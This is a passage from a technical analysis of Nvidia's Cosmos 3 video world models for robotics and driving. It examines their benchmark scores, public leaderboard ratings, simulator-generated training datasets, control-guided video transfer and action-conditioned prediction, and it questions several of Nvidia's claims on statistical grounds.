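Nvidia calculates a margin of error of about 0.6 points for the overall scores by treating all 10,000 possible answers per model as independent. But answers about the same video are related, because one badly generated object, such as a forklift, can make the video fail several questions. If the answers about each video were perfectly correlated, there would be only 500 independent results and the margin would be about 2.7 points. The right figure is probably between the two. Super and Veo are therefore tied on image-to-video,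 and Veo's two-point lead on text-to-video is less certain than it looks.

Super scores far lower on Human World Bench than on HUE, partly because the two tests count failures differently. If a finger sinks into a cup, the video may lose one answer in twenty on HUE, but the whole video can fail for plausibility on Human World Bench. Human World Bench's stricter count is more relevant to training data because a robot that learns to grasp from the video needs to see accurate contact.

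Super scored 71.9, the best result and almost double the 38.7 of the 14-billion-parameter Predict 2.5. Its 4.1-point lead over Veo could be due to chance, because a pass rate near 70 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points if each model made one video per sample. Nvidia doesn't publish separate pass rates for instruction following and physical plausibility, so Super's lead may come from either or both.

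### Sound

Cosmos-SoundBench contains 144 prompts for sounds other than speech, such as impacts, tools, vehicles and water. Language models list the sounds each prompt requires, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether those sounds are present and match the visible events. A separate program rates the technical quality of the audio.

Nano scores highest for timing and matching, with 8.16 out of 10 against 8.06 for Seedance and 8.01 for Veo. Its technical quality is lower, at 6.32 against 7.06 and 6.68, so both rivals score higher overall. In an example from *Cosmos 3*, the sound peaks sharply at each hammer stroke and not between strokes. For a robot that listens for contact, that timing matters more than a clean recording. However, no people took part in the scoring, and the differences in timing scores are small.

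### What public votes reward

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, shows people two clips made from the same image and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, where the gap between two models predicts how often voters will prefer one over the other. On 28 May 2026, Nvidia's Image2Video had a rating of 1,246 on the silent-video leaderboard, ranking first among models with open weights and 22nd overall. The next open model, LTX-2 Pro, had 1,192, so voters should prefer Nvidia's clip about 58% of the time.

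Cosmos 3 kept its lead among open models into the summer. Nvidia's *Cosmos3 Super Image2Video 4Step* ranks the faster, four-step version first on 17 July. MiniMax H3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has since overtaken both that version and the original. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which includes models released in October 2026, lists H3 at 1,356 on its leaderboard for silent video, the four-step version at 1,275 and the original at 1,253. These scores suggest that voters would prefer H3 to the original about 64% of the time. Google's Gemini Omni Flash leads the board at 1,368.

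These ratings are not directly comparable with those from May, because Artificial Analysis now relies on evaluators it has vetted and counts public votes on silent video only if they were cast before 2026. Veo 3.1, the strongest closed model in several of the June tests, ranks 13th on the leaderboard for video with sound, behind newer models from Google, ByteDance and Alibaba.

Nvidia's ranking fell much further for images. On 28 May, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image ranked first among open models and fourth overall, with the help of an automated workflow that prepared its prompts. In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* that includes September 2026 releases, it ranks 48th, with a plausible range from 41st to 54th. New competitors don't fully explain the drop, since FLUX.2 dev, an open model from November 2025, now ranks slightly above it. A change in the voters or the prompts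 could have contributed.

Votes for the more appealing clip don't directly measure physical accuracy, though a voter may notice a box passing through a shelf. Results from Nvidia's image training hint at how far appeal and physical content can diverge. On UniGenBench, which counts how many stated requirements an image meets, post-training raised Super's score from 85.2 to 93.3 on the 600 general prompts. On 570 prompts about Physical AI, the score went from 89.6 to 89.5.

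### Comparison with filmed outcomes

Physics-IQ compares the generated video with a recording of what actually happened, without using voters or judges. It uses 396 real scenes from three fixed viewpoints, covering solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The generator receives either one frame or the first three seconds and must produce the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the two videos, and measures how far their pixels differ.

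Two recordings of the same experiment never match perfectly, because a ball bounces slightly differently each time. The benchmark therefore scales the result so that 100 is the agreement between two real recordings. If real recordings reached an overlap of 0.8 and the generated video reached 0.4, the score on that measure would be about 50, which would not mean that half the videos were right.

| Starting material | Model | Without selection | Best of several |
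|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Cosmos 3 Super | 43.8 | 48.9 |
| One image | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 42.3 | 46.4 |
| One image | Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| One image | Wan2.2-A14B | 38.3 | 44.4 |
| Three-second clip | Cosmos 3 Super | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Three-second clip | Magi-1 (open) | 56.0 | 62.6 |
| Three-second clip | Cosmos 3 Nano | 50.2 | 57.7 |

Super has the highest score in every column, which supports Nvidia's claim to lead as of June. Part of the jump from 43.8 to 59.7 comes from the clip containing information that a photograph lacks, such as whether a ball in the air is rising or falling. Even with the clip, Super scores 40 points below a second real recording.

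In the last column, the generator makes several videos of the same scene, and a separate scoring method called WMReward picks one. This does not train the network further. The videos differ because each starts from different noise, and a selector that picks one with better movement even some of the time will raise the average. If 40 per cent of videos were good, at least one of four would be good 87 per cent of the time, and a perfect selector would always find it. The actual gains are much smaller, between 3.6 and 7.5 points, because selectors make mistakes and some scenes produce no good video.

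Selection also changes the comparison between models. Wan2.2-A14B with selection scores 44.4, more than Super without it, and Super's lead over Magi-1 shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.8. A developer making training data can discard bad clips the same way, but has to generate every clip several times.

The benchmark is an imperfect measure of physical accuracy. A video can keep many of its points even if a box changes shape while moving along the right path, and it loses some if a correct fall starts half a second late. Nvidia also had a language model write a text prompt from the starting frame or clip, so Super's score partly reflects that model's correct predictions.

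Physics-IQ and the HUE questions about geometry and physical laws both indicate that Cosmos 3 was among the most physically accurate generators in mid-2026, but that its physical accuracy was still well behind its visual quality. Its video is useful for training a camera system to recognise a fallen box at dusk. A developer teaching a system how far the box slides or how soon a loaded forklift can stop should use movement from a recording or a simulator instead, because none of these tests checked distances or speeds in physical units.

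## Working with Omniverse and Isaac simulation

A physics simulator can supply the distances and speeds that generated video gets wrong. If a simulated forklift travelling at 3 metres per second locks its wheels on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the software calculates a slide of about 0.76 metres. It also stores the position of every pallet and worker throughout. These numbers are exact for the simulated warehouse, although an oily patch on a real floor could double the slide. The weakness of simulated footage is that it looks too clean. Floors are spotless and boxes have even colours, so a camera system trained only on such pictures may fail when the building's paint is scuffed and the camera's lens is dirty.

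Cosmos 3 and simulators have opposite strengths, so Nvidia combines them. The simulators produce training videos for Cosmos 3, which also turns simulator output into realistic video.

### What each tool does

Omniverse is a set of software libraries for building simulated 3D scenes. According to Nvidia's November 2026 description, they provide physics, rendering and simulated sensors that run on graphics processors. Developers store the scenes in OpenUSD, a format that can combine a factory's design files, 3D objects and measurements from the real site. Some developers now have AI agents assemble much of a scene from written instructions.

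Isaac Sim is Nvidia's robot simulator and uses Omniverse technology. It calculates how joints move and objects collide, and renders what a robot's cameras would see. An Omniverse tool called Replicator varies objects and lighting between runs and exports labels for the images. Isaac Lab is a framework for training and testing robot policies inside the simulator, usually in many copies of a scene at once. Researchers have long taught robots to walk this way. Docca reports that they now also use simulation for delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables, and that Nvidia introduced Isaac Lab 3.0 in November.

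None of this requires Cosmos. According to Nvidia, the forklift maker KION is working with Accenture and Siemens to build simulated warehouses with Nvidia's tools, which it uses to train and test autonomous forklifts for the logistics company GXO. Cosmos becomes useful when the forklift's camera system has to handle how a real building looks.

### Five datasets made in simulation

Nvidia made five synthetic datasets for the generator's mid-training and released all of them. *Cosmos 3* describes how.

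| Dataset | Content | Size | Labels supplied with the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG-PhyxSim | Objects that collide, fall and roll | 76,489 runs, four cameras each | Depth, object outlines, motion of every object, captions |
| SDG-RobotSim | Robots moving, handling objects and colliding | 386,270 clips | Captions and camera data, others for some clips |
| SDG-DriveSim | Traffic, including rare and dangerous events | 264,000 clips, 1,467 hours | Captions |
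| SDG-SynHuman | Digital people indoors and in cities | 236,937 clips, 5,841 hours | Depth and camera position |
| SDG-Warehouse | Accidents and routine work in warehouses | 122,952 clips, 412 hours | Depth, object outlines, boxes, camera position |

SDG-PhyxSim has ten types of scene, including dominoes, bowling, billiards, collapsing towers and a wrecking ball. Isaac Sim calculates 16 physics steps for each video frame, or 480 per second, so a fast ball is less likely to pass through a pin between steps. A random seed sets the objects' sizes, masses, materials and starting speeds, and anyone with the scene file can replay the run. The labels include each object's mass, friction and velocity. *Cosmos 3* says in its main text that the dataset also covers fluids and soft materials, but all ten scene types in the release involve solid objects, so a generator won't learn from this data how a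 spilled liquid spreads.

For SDG-RobotSim, Nvidia combined several existing ways of generating robot data. Humanoid movement makes up 44 per cent of the clips, handling objects 29 per cent and collisions 27 per cent. A vision-language model helped to find visible simulation faults. (A summary table in *Cosmos 3* gives only 208,022 clips, without explaining the difference.)

For SDG-DriveSim, a language model converts a written request such as "a van cuts in ahead of the car in fog" into a scene that the simulator can run, and software then makes up to ten versions with different times of day, clouds, road surfaces and vehicles. Cut-ins account for a third of the clips and emergency vehicles for under 3 per cent. The dataset is less varied than one would expect from its clip count, because it has only nine maps, eight pedestrian models and three pedestrian animations. SDG-SynHuman is much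 more varied, with 4,050 digital people and 8,184 animations.

SDG-Warehouse covers four events: a forklift narrowly missing a worker, a forklift hitting a shelf, a fire with an evacuation, and a worker picking up a box. Companies rarely release security footage of accidents, but the simulator reliably produces them, films them with several cameras, and records details such as the worker's distance from the forklift.

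### What the datasets changed

The five datasets make up between 1 and 2 per cent of the clips in the mid-training video collection, although Nvidia may have used them more often than that share suggests. To check that they add something new, Nvidia used an embedding model to compare them with the pre-training videos. On average, a pre-training clip had a similarity of 0.80 to the nearest of 20,000 pre-training clusters. The averages for the synthetic datasets were lower, ranging from 0.59 for SDG-PhyxSim to 0.71 for SDG-Warehouse.

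Nvidia concludes that the datasets cover rare content missing from web video. Some of the distance between the datasets and web video could also come from their rendered look, since an embedding model may separate a rendered forklift from a filmed one even when both do the same thing.

A more direct test was to train copies of the pre-trained Nano further, one on each dataset and one on all five, and score them on PAIBench-G for text-to-video generation. The next table shows how much each copy's scores changed from the pre-trained Nano's. "Own subject" is the PAIBench-G category closest to the dataset's content.

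| Added data | Own subject | Change in own subject | Change for robots | Change for humans | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDG-PhyxSim | Physics | +0.14 | +0.80 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| SDG-RobotSim | Robots | +0.23 | +0.23 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| SDG-DriveSim | Self-driving vehicles | −0.38 | +0.89 | −0.55 | +0.09 |
| SDG-SynHuman | Humans | −0.38 | +1.23 | −0.38 | +0.12 |
| SDG-Warehouse | Industry | −0.03 | +0.60 | −0.45 | +0.07 |
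| All five | – | – | +0.31 | −0.47 | +0.10 |

The combined data raised eight of the nine scores, which Nvidia calls "broad and balanced gains", but the overall gain is a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Three of the five datasets slightly lowered the score for their own subject, and the other four datasets each raised the robot score more than the robot dataset did. One would expect a different pattern if each simulator had taught the generator its own subject. *Cosmos 3* also doesn't report results for a copy of the generator given the same amount of extra training on real video, so further training of any kind could explain some of the changes.

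The score for humans fell every time. Nvidia says this is because simulators can't yet reproduce the subtleties of human appearance and movement. That can't be the whole reason, because the largest drop came from SDG-PhyxSim, whose scenes contain balls, blocks and other objects but no people. Training on any rendered footage may have made the generator forget some of what it had learned from footage of real people. SDG-SynHuman caused the smallest drop, so its digital humans may have helped a little.

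PAIBench-G is also a poor test for this question because it doesn't measure motion well, and accurate motion is a simulator's main advantage. A comparison on Physics-IQ, which uses filmed outcomes, would have been more informative. Nvidia mixed the synthetic clips with real ones in mid-training, a sensible precaution given the losses on humans.

### From a simulated warehouse to realistic video

In the other direction, video transfer gives simulator output a realistic look. Suppose a team wants to train a warehouse camera to raise an alarm when a forklift comes too close to a worker. In Isaac Sim, one Replicator tool arranges the shelves, boxes and lamps, and another places the workers, the forklift and the cameras. The team runs the simulation for 12 seconds, about the average length of a clip in SDG-Warehouse. A worker steps out from behind a shelf and the forklift passes 40 centimetres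 away. The simulator exports the ordinary rendered video, the control videos, and bounding boxes around the worker and the forklift in every frame.

The team then chooses a control, which determines what the generator has to preserve. A depth map fixes the shape and position of solid objects, but a yellow safety line painted on the floor has no depth of its own, so the generator can leave it out or move it. A segmentation map, which gives each object its own colour, fixes the objects' outlines. An edge map fixes contours and can include the safety line. A blurred video keeps the layout and the rough colours and brightness, so it is a bad choice for turning day into night.

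For SDG-Warehouse, Nvidia computed the edge maps from a render that shows the objects in flat identifying colours with simple shading. Edges taken from the ordinary render would include the borders of shadows, so the generator would have to keep the original lighting. Using the flat-colour render lets the generator change the lighting, but the edge map may lose markings that aren't separate objects.

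Next, the team writes a description for each version it wants, for example a night shift with one broken lamp, low sun through the loading door, or a dusty hall with old shelving. With ten descriptions, it can make ten clips from one simulated run. At 480p and 30 frames per second, a 12-second clip and its control video come to about 71,000 tokens, just under the 74,000 the generator handled in training. At 720p, the two videos would need more than twice as many tokens, so the team would have to make the clip in pieces. The team also has to use Nano or Super, because the smaller Edge did not support video transfer as of August, according to Nvidia.

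The main attraction of the method is that all ten clips keep the simulator's labels. Nobody has to draw a box around the worker in each of 360 frames, and the 40-centimetre distance is taken from the simulator rather than estimated from the picture. The simulator works at 1920 by 1080 pixels and the generator at 832 by 480, so the software has to resize the box coordinates in the same way as the video.

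Finally, the team checks each clip. A program can estimate depth or object outlines from the generated video and compare them with the simulator's. It should catch a forklift that has drifted out of its bounding box. It also needs to look for people the generator has added, because they have no boxes, and a detector trained on the clip would learn to ignore workers in the background.

### Separate weights for text and control

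The description and the control video can conflict. If the description calls for heavy fog, the far end of the aisle should be hidden, but the depth map still contains every shelf there. Cosmos 3 therefore uses separate guidance weights for the description and the control video.

At every step, the generator makes three predictions. One uses the description and the control video, one uses the description alone, and one uses the control video with the negative prompt. *Cosmos 3* explains in words how it combines them. If a weight of 1 means no exaggeration, as in standard guidance, the rule can be written like this:

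$$v = v_{\text{both}} + (w_{\text{text}}-1)(v_{\text{both}}-v_{\text{negative}}) + (w_{\text{control}}-1)(v_{\text{both}}-v_{\text{text only}})$$

Subtracting the negative-prompt prediction from the prediction with both inputs isolates the effect of the description, and subtracting the text-only prediction instead isolates the effect of the control video. Each difference is multiplied by its weight minus 1, then added to the prediction with both inputs. Nvidia's default weights are 3 for text and 1.5 for control. If the three predictions for one value are 1.0 with both inputs, 0.9 with the negative prompt and 0.6 with text only, the result is 1.0 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4.

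Raising the text weight should make the fog thicker, and raising the control weight should hold the shelves in place more firmly. A team that needs exact labels would favor a higher control weight and accept milder weather. Setting the two weights separately requires a third prediction at each step, so a clip made in 50 steps takes 150 passes through the generator, compared with 100 for ordinary guidance.

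### How closely the video follows the control

PAIBench-C measures this on 600 real clips, with 200 each of robot arms, driving and everyday activities filmed from a person's viewpoint. Software derives a control video from each clip, and the model generates a new video from the control and a description. The software then derives the same type of control from the new video and compares the two controls.

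Nvidia compared Cosmos 3 with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, its previous model for the task. The older model has a separate add-on network for each type of control, while Cosmos 3 processes every type with the same weights.

| Measure | Super | Nano | Transfer2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 10.14 | 10.39 | 9.49 |
| Overlap of object outlines | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Match of blurred videos | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
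| Match of edges | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Both Cosmos 3 models beat the older Transfer2.5 on every measure, so a model evidently doesn't need separate add-ons to follow controls well. The result doesn't show that a shared network is better, because the Cosmos 3 models are much larger. Transfer2.5 has 2 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *cosmos transfer2.5*, and Nano has 16 billion. Nvidia also tuned the guidance weights for Cosmos 3 on PAIBench-C itself.

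The overlap score is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If the generator drew a forklift at the right size but shifted it sideways by 16 per cent of its width, the overlap would be about 0.72, the same as Nano's average. The real errors are probably smaller, since the program that finds the outlines also makes mistakes. Harmless changes also lower the edge score, which is about 0.5, because a new texture or shadow creates edges that the original didn't have.

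For driving, Nvidia used AVBench-C, a set of 486 clips from a single camera. The control is a rendered road layout like those Nvidia used in mid-training, with the boxes around vehicles shaded to distinguish front from back. Programs checked the car's path, the positions of objects and conditions such as the weather. Trained annotators also rated each video from 1 to 3 for realism and for how well it matched the layout.

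| Measure | Super | Nano | Transfer2.5 for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of the car's path per metre (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Match of moving objects | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Match of fixed objects | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Match of weather, time of day and road surface | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Video quality, rated by people | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Lane accuracy, rated by people | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.47 |

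Video quality clearly improved, from 2.59 for the older model to 2.86 for Cosmos 3 Super. Lane accuracy barely changed, from 2.47 to 2.45 for Super and 2.50 for Nano. Nvidia says that on every measure, at least one size of Cosmos 3 beats the older model, but both sizes score 0.01 lower on fixed objects. Nvidia also says the fixed-object score is close to its upper limit, which may be true, but the comparison leaves out the real recordings, whose score would show where that limit is.

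The averages also give a rough idea of how common lane errors are. A rating of 3 means lanes, crossings and objects are mostly in the right place, 2 means a few lanes are missing, and 1 means most lanes are missing or objects are misplaced. If the annotators gave only whole numbers, Super's average of 2.45 means between 27 and 55 per cent of its ratings were below 3. For video quality, the range is only 7 to 14 per cent.

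### When a lane and its label disagree

If the generator moves a lane line, the simulator's label no longer matches the image. Suppose the simulator places a line 1.8 metres to the left of the car, and the generator draws it at 1.3 metres. The clip looks fine, but its label marks bare asphalt, and a lane detector trained on it learns to report lines half a metre away from the paint. Errors that fall evenly on both sides mostly make the detector less precise, but if the generator tends to draw lanes too narrow, the detector will learn a consistent bias.

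When a line is missing but the label still marks it, the detector learns to report a line from the shape of the road alone. This can be useful when snow covers the markings, but it is dangerous at roadworks where the old markings have been deliberately removed.

For a driving policy, the inherited label is the path the car should take. In the simulator, the car stays in the middle of its lane. If the lane shifts in the generated video, the car appears with two wheels over the line, but its path is still labeled as correct.

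These errors are harder to spot in better-looking video, because a reviewer without the road layout sees a convincing street. For this reason, Nvidia's annotators had the expected layout beside the video. A team could automatically run a lane detector on each generated clip and reject those whose detected lanes don't match the simulator's. But detectors fail most often in rain and darkness, so this check would reject many good clips of the conditions the team wanted more of.

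Some labels stay correct even if objects in the transferred video shift by half a metre, such as "a pedestrian is crossing" or the order in which two cars reach a junction. A team could use transferred video for these labels and keep the simulator's own pictures, or real recordings, for measuring lane positions.

### The Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint

Doing this for a million clips is mostly a problem of organisation. At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia introduced the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, an open design for a pipeline that selects existing data, generates variations and evaluates the results. Cosmos models generate the variations. OSMO, Nvidia's software for running such workflows, assigns the jobs to computers, which is useful because simulation, video generation and training can each need different machines.

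Nvidia also publishes open tools for the first and last stages. Cosmos Curator cuts up, annotates, filters and deduplicates recordings, and Cosmos Evaluator scores generated videos automatically. Early users of the blueprint include the robotics companies FieldAI, Skild AI and Teradyne Robotics, and the video companies Linker Vision and Milestone Systems. Microsoft Azure and Nebius were the first cloud services to offer it.

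The evaluation stage largely determines the data's cost and quality. If 60 per cent of clips pass, a team must generate about 1,670 to get 1,000 usable ones. A lenient test saves money but lets more bad labels through, and a test of picture quality alone would miss the lane errors in AVBench-C. Nvidia's announcement includes no pass rates, error rates or evidence on whether robots or vehicles trained on the output perform better.

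### Generating a robot's camera view

Ordinary video transfer needs the complete control video before it starts, because every generated frame depends on all the others. When a robot is acting in a simulator, that video doesn't exist yet, since the scene two seconds from now depends on what the robot does in the meantime. Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer, one of the models from November 2026, instead generates four frames at a time from the controls received so far.

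*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* describes how Nvidia converted Nano in four stages. The researchers first trained the model further on control videos with its usual attention. They then blocked its access to future frames and trained it to continue from real earlier frames. In the third stage, the model learned to do in a few steps what had taken 50. In the last, it was trained to continue from its own output, because in use it has to build on frames that already contain small errors.

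The conversion reduced accuracy. On 600 clips from the same three collections as PAIBench-C, the score for matching edges fell from 0.47 after the first stage to 0.34 in the finished model, and the depth error rose from 0.53 to 0.62. Nvidia emphasises a comparison with a standard Cosmos 3 model, which scored 0.21 for edges. That score is unusually low, since Nvidia reported 0.49 for Nano in June on what appears to be the same kind of test. The claimed improvement may therefore depend on the settings.

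Nvidia then used Sim-Transfer to generate the camera images for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. The policy controlling the robot was a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 further trained on 402 demonstrations with a real robot. It received a camera image, the state of the joints and the instruction, and returned 16 movements. Isaac Lab simulated these movements, calculating the physics 240 times per second. After every four movements, it exported a new depth map, from which Sim-Transfer generated the next four frames. The last of the 16 frames became the policy's next camera image.

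In this arrangement, the simulator, not the network, controls the physics. If the network draws the apple two centimetres too far to the left, the simulated apple stays where it was and the robot's hand may miss it. The simulator also determines whether the robot has succeeded, so a video that only looks like success doesn't count.

The researchers compared Sim-Transfer with Isaac's own renderer from 32 matching starting positions in each condition. Unless the table lists a different number, the policy had 15,000 training steps.

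| Condition | Successes with Isaac's renderer | Successes with Sim-Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scene | 22 | 27 |
| Green apple | 20 | 24 |
| Red plate | 22 | 19 |
| Green apple, red plate and white cloth | 16 | 17 |
| Standard scene, policy at 5,000 steps | 17 | 20 |
| Standard scene, policy at 10,000 steps | 16 | 12 |
| Standard scene, policy at 20,000 steps | 24 | 21 |
| Standard scene, policy at 30,000 steps | 18 | 18 |
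| Standard scene, policy at 40,000 steps | 17 | 19 |

Nvidia highlights the first row, where the success rate rises from 69 to 84 per cent. But the researchers had adjusted the scene description using the same policy and starting positions, and a difference of five successes in 32 trials could easily be chance. In the other eight conditions combined, the robot succeeded 150 times out of 256 with Isaac's renderer and the same number with Sim-Transfer.

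A tie is still useful because it shows that the generated view preserves enough of the scene for a robot to act on, even though the model's only information about the apple's position came from a depth map. It doesn't support the idea that realistic pictures help a policy trained on real ones. It matters more to a developer which view better predicts how the policy will do on the physical robot, and success counts from a simulator can't show that.

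Long runs are a weak point. In the robot test, the model kept its first three compressed frames and the 30 most recent ones, which cover about four seconds. If the apple is hidden for longer than that, the model has little besides the scene description and those first frames to keep the apple's colour the same. A vision-language model rated the short benchmark clips 5.0 out of 10 for quality on average, but only about 2.5 for 16 clips lasting 20 seconds. The scenes also differed, so length may not be the only cause.

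On one GB200 processor, Sim-Transfer produced about 9.9 frames per second, or four frames every 0.4 seconds, after a start-up delay of six to seven seconds. The standard model took 43 seconds for each block of about 120 frames. Further optimisation raised Sim-Transfer's speed to 15.9 frames per second, about half the rate of 30-frame-per-second video. This is acceptable for a test, because the simulator can pause until the frames are ready. The speed is a bigger problem for training in Isaac Lab, where copies of the robot learn in parallel. Nvidia measured these speeds with one video per processor, so 1,000 simulated robots would need 1,000 processors to keep the same pace.

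## Predicting the effects of actions

In the apple test with Sim-Transfer, Isaac Lab calculated where the apple went and the network only drew it. Forward dynamics doesn't use a simulator, so the generator has to predict from its training whether the apple is lifted, rolls away or stays on the table.

### One format for hands, arms, cars and cameras

A car takes steering and pedal commands, a robot arm takes joint angles or motor currents, and a camera carried through a building takes no commands at all. *Cosmos 3* ignores these differences and records only the movement that results. It starts from the *pose* of a body, meaning its position and orientation, which robotics software stores as a matrix $T$. An action is the later pose as measured from the earlier one:

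$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t$$

If $p$ is the position and $R$ is the rotation matrix, the shift is $R_{t-1}^{\top}(p_t - p_{t-1})$ and the rotation is $R_{t-1}^{\top}R_t$.

Suppose a gripper points straight down at a cup and descends from 30 to 28 centimetres above the table while it closes. In room coordinates, its height falls by 2 centimetres. Cosmos 3 measures from the gripper itself, with the z-axis along the fingers, so the same movement is 2 centimetres forward, or (0, 0, 0.02) in metres. The gripper hasn't turned, so the rotation is the identity matrix, whose first two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If 1 means fully open and the gripper closes to 0.6, the complete action before normalisation is:

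$$(0,\;0,\;0.02,\;\;1,\;0,\;0,\;\;0,\;1,\;0,\;\;0.6)$$

The same ten numbers describe a gripper reaching 2 centimetres horizontally into a cupboard while closing to 0.6, so the network doesn't have to learn "forward" separately for each direction the gripper can point.

Three angles are enough to describe a rotation, but their values can jump when the orientation barely changes. Orientations of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, yet their average, 180 degrees, points the opposite way. The six numbers, a format that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2019, change smoothly. A predicted set of six rarely forms an exact rotation, so the software uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to convert it into a valid rotation matrix.

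Cosmos 3 records every part of an action as a change except the grip. For the grip, it records how far the gripper is open at that moment, because a change of zero would not distinguish an empty open gripper from a closed one carrying a glass. For human hands, it records the position of each fingertip relative to the wrist.

| Body | Own viewpoint | Hands or grippers | Grip | Numbers per action |
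|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or moving camera | 9 | – | – | 9 |
| One robot arm with a fixed camera | – | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Two-armed robot with a head camera | 9 | 2 × 9 | 2 × 1 | 29 |
| Person with a head camera | 9 | 2 × 9 | 2 × 15 | 57 |

Each type of body has its own small input and output layers. Nano represents every token as 4,096 numbers, so the two layers for a single arm have about 86,000 weights in total, out of the model's 16 billion. A team that adds a new robot has to train these layers from scratch, but can start the rest of the model from weights already trained on other bodies.

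Nvidia calculates most of each action from recorded positions, not from the commands sent to the motors. If a robot arm is set to push a heavy crate by 2 centimetres but stalls after 5 millimetres, the recorded action is 5 millimetres. The generator therefore learns the effects of movements that actually happened. A policy, however, outputs intended movements. Given an intended push of 2 centimetres, the generator may show the crate sliding the full distance even if the real arm would stall. To predict the stall, a developer would need to model the robot's controller separately.

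### 61,300 hours of recorded movement

Most of the action data for mid-training is first-person video of people using their hands, which accounts for 41,000 of the 61,300 hours (about 67 per cent). Driving makes up 16 per cent (9,800 hours), robots 9 per cent (5,500 hours) and other moving cameras 8 per cent (4,900 hours).

Mixing human and robot data makes sense if a cup responds to fingers much as it responds to a gripper. All bodies share the weights between the input and output layers, so whatever the model learns about tipping cups from human video is available when a robot closes its gripper. The assumption is weakest at the point of contact. A simple gripper holds a wine glass at two points, so the glass can swing between them in a way it can't when five fingers wrap around it.

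Nvidia's published comparisons provide more evidence about sharing between tasks than about sharing between bodies. In the PushT experiment, joint training improved inverse dynamics but increased the squared error in forward dynamics by about 23 per cent. Mid-training helped specialised models, but the benefit can't be attributed to one kind of body because that stage added human, car, camera and robot movements together, along with video transfer.

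Nvidia used a different mixture of training data for Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Bimanual, the interactive model from November that predicts the results of actions. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* reports that camera movement and robot data each made up 40 per cent of the sampling, and human video 20 per cent. According to the paper, the human video helped the model generalise to robots. Every training stage used the same proportions, so comparing the stages doesn't show how much it helped.

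### Recovering movement from video

Inverse dynamics could turn ordinary dashcam footage into driving data. The generator outputs one change of pose for each step, and software multiplies them together to get the car's path:

$$T_t = T_0\,\Delta T_1\,\Delta T_2 \cdots \Delta T_t$$

The multiplication also accumulates errors. Suppose a car drives 100 metres straight ahead in 100 steps, and every predicted step turns 0.1 degrees too far to the left. By the end, the heading is off by 10 degrees and the recovered path is almost 9 metres to the left of the real one. A method can therefore have a small average error per step and still produce a path that is far off.

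Distance is also hard to estimate. Video from a single camera looks the same if the street is half as large and the car half as fast, so the generator has to infer scale from familiar things such as lane widths and other cars. It will probably do this less accurately in a quarry than on a city street.

For human video, the output is a set of wrist poses and fingertip positions. They describe how a person put a plate into a rack, but a two-finger gripper can't copy them directly. Another program has to translate them into a grasp the robot can make.

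### Predicting robot video from actions

In the robot forward dynamics test, Super scores 26.0, Nano 25.5 and Ctrl-World, a specialised open model, 23.0. Nvidia had post-trained both Cosmos models for the task. The score compares predicted frames with the recorded ones, pixel by pixel. It is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

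A gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. A typical pixel is off by about 7 per cent of the brightness range at 23.0 decibels and by about 5 per cent at 26.0. Super is four times as large as Nano and scores half a decibel higher, which means its squared error is 11 per cent lower.

The improvement over Ctrl-World is substantial, but a pixel score gives every part of the frame the same weight, so it can rank a video that gets a grasp wrong above one that gets it right. For example, a robot might lift a cup that covers 1 per cent of the frame, while the predicted video leaves the cup on the table. The wrong pixels are where the cup still stands and where it should be, which together make up 2 per cent of the frame. If they differ from the recording by 30 per cent of the brightness range and everything else is perfect, the prediction scores 27.4 decibels, which is better than Super's average.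 A prediction that gets the lift right but makes the whole frame 6 per cent too bright scores 24.4 decibels.

When Cosmos 3 works as a policy, it generates actions and video together, so the two have to agree. Sharing attention at every step encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it. The video could show a glass in the sink while the actions stop 5 centimetres short of the sink. A developer can feed the generated actions back in as a forward dynamics request and compare the two videos, but the same weights produce both, so both may contain the same mistake. Running the actions in Isaac Sim or on the robot is a better check.

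### From clips to interaction

The standard generator needs every action before it starts, but a policy or a person with a joystick chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The interactive models therefore generate output in short chunks, continuing each time from what they just produced.

Nvidia uploaded the four 16-billion-parameter checkpoints on 20 October, about two weeks before it announced them, according to a summary for Korean developers by Park (2026), *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션*. The table gives the speeds Nvidia measured for the three interactive ones.

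| Model | What guides each chunk | Frames per chunk | Frames per second | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Bimanual | Actions | 8 | 48.1 | 1 GB300 |
| Sim-Transfer | A simulator's control video | 4 | 15.9 | 1 GB200 |
| Sim-Auto, one camera | A rendered road layout | 12 | 32.6 | 1 GB200 |
| Sim-Auto, seven cameras and lidar | A rendered road layout | 12 | 16.7 | 16 GB200 |

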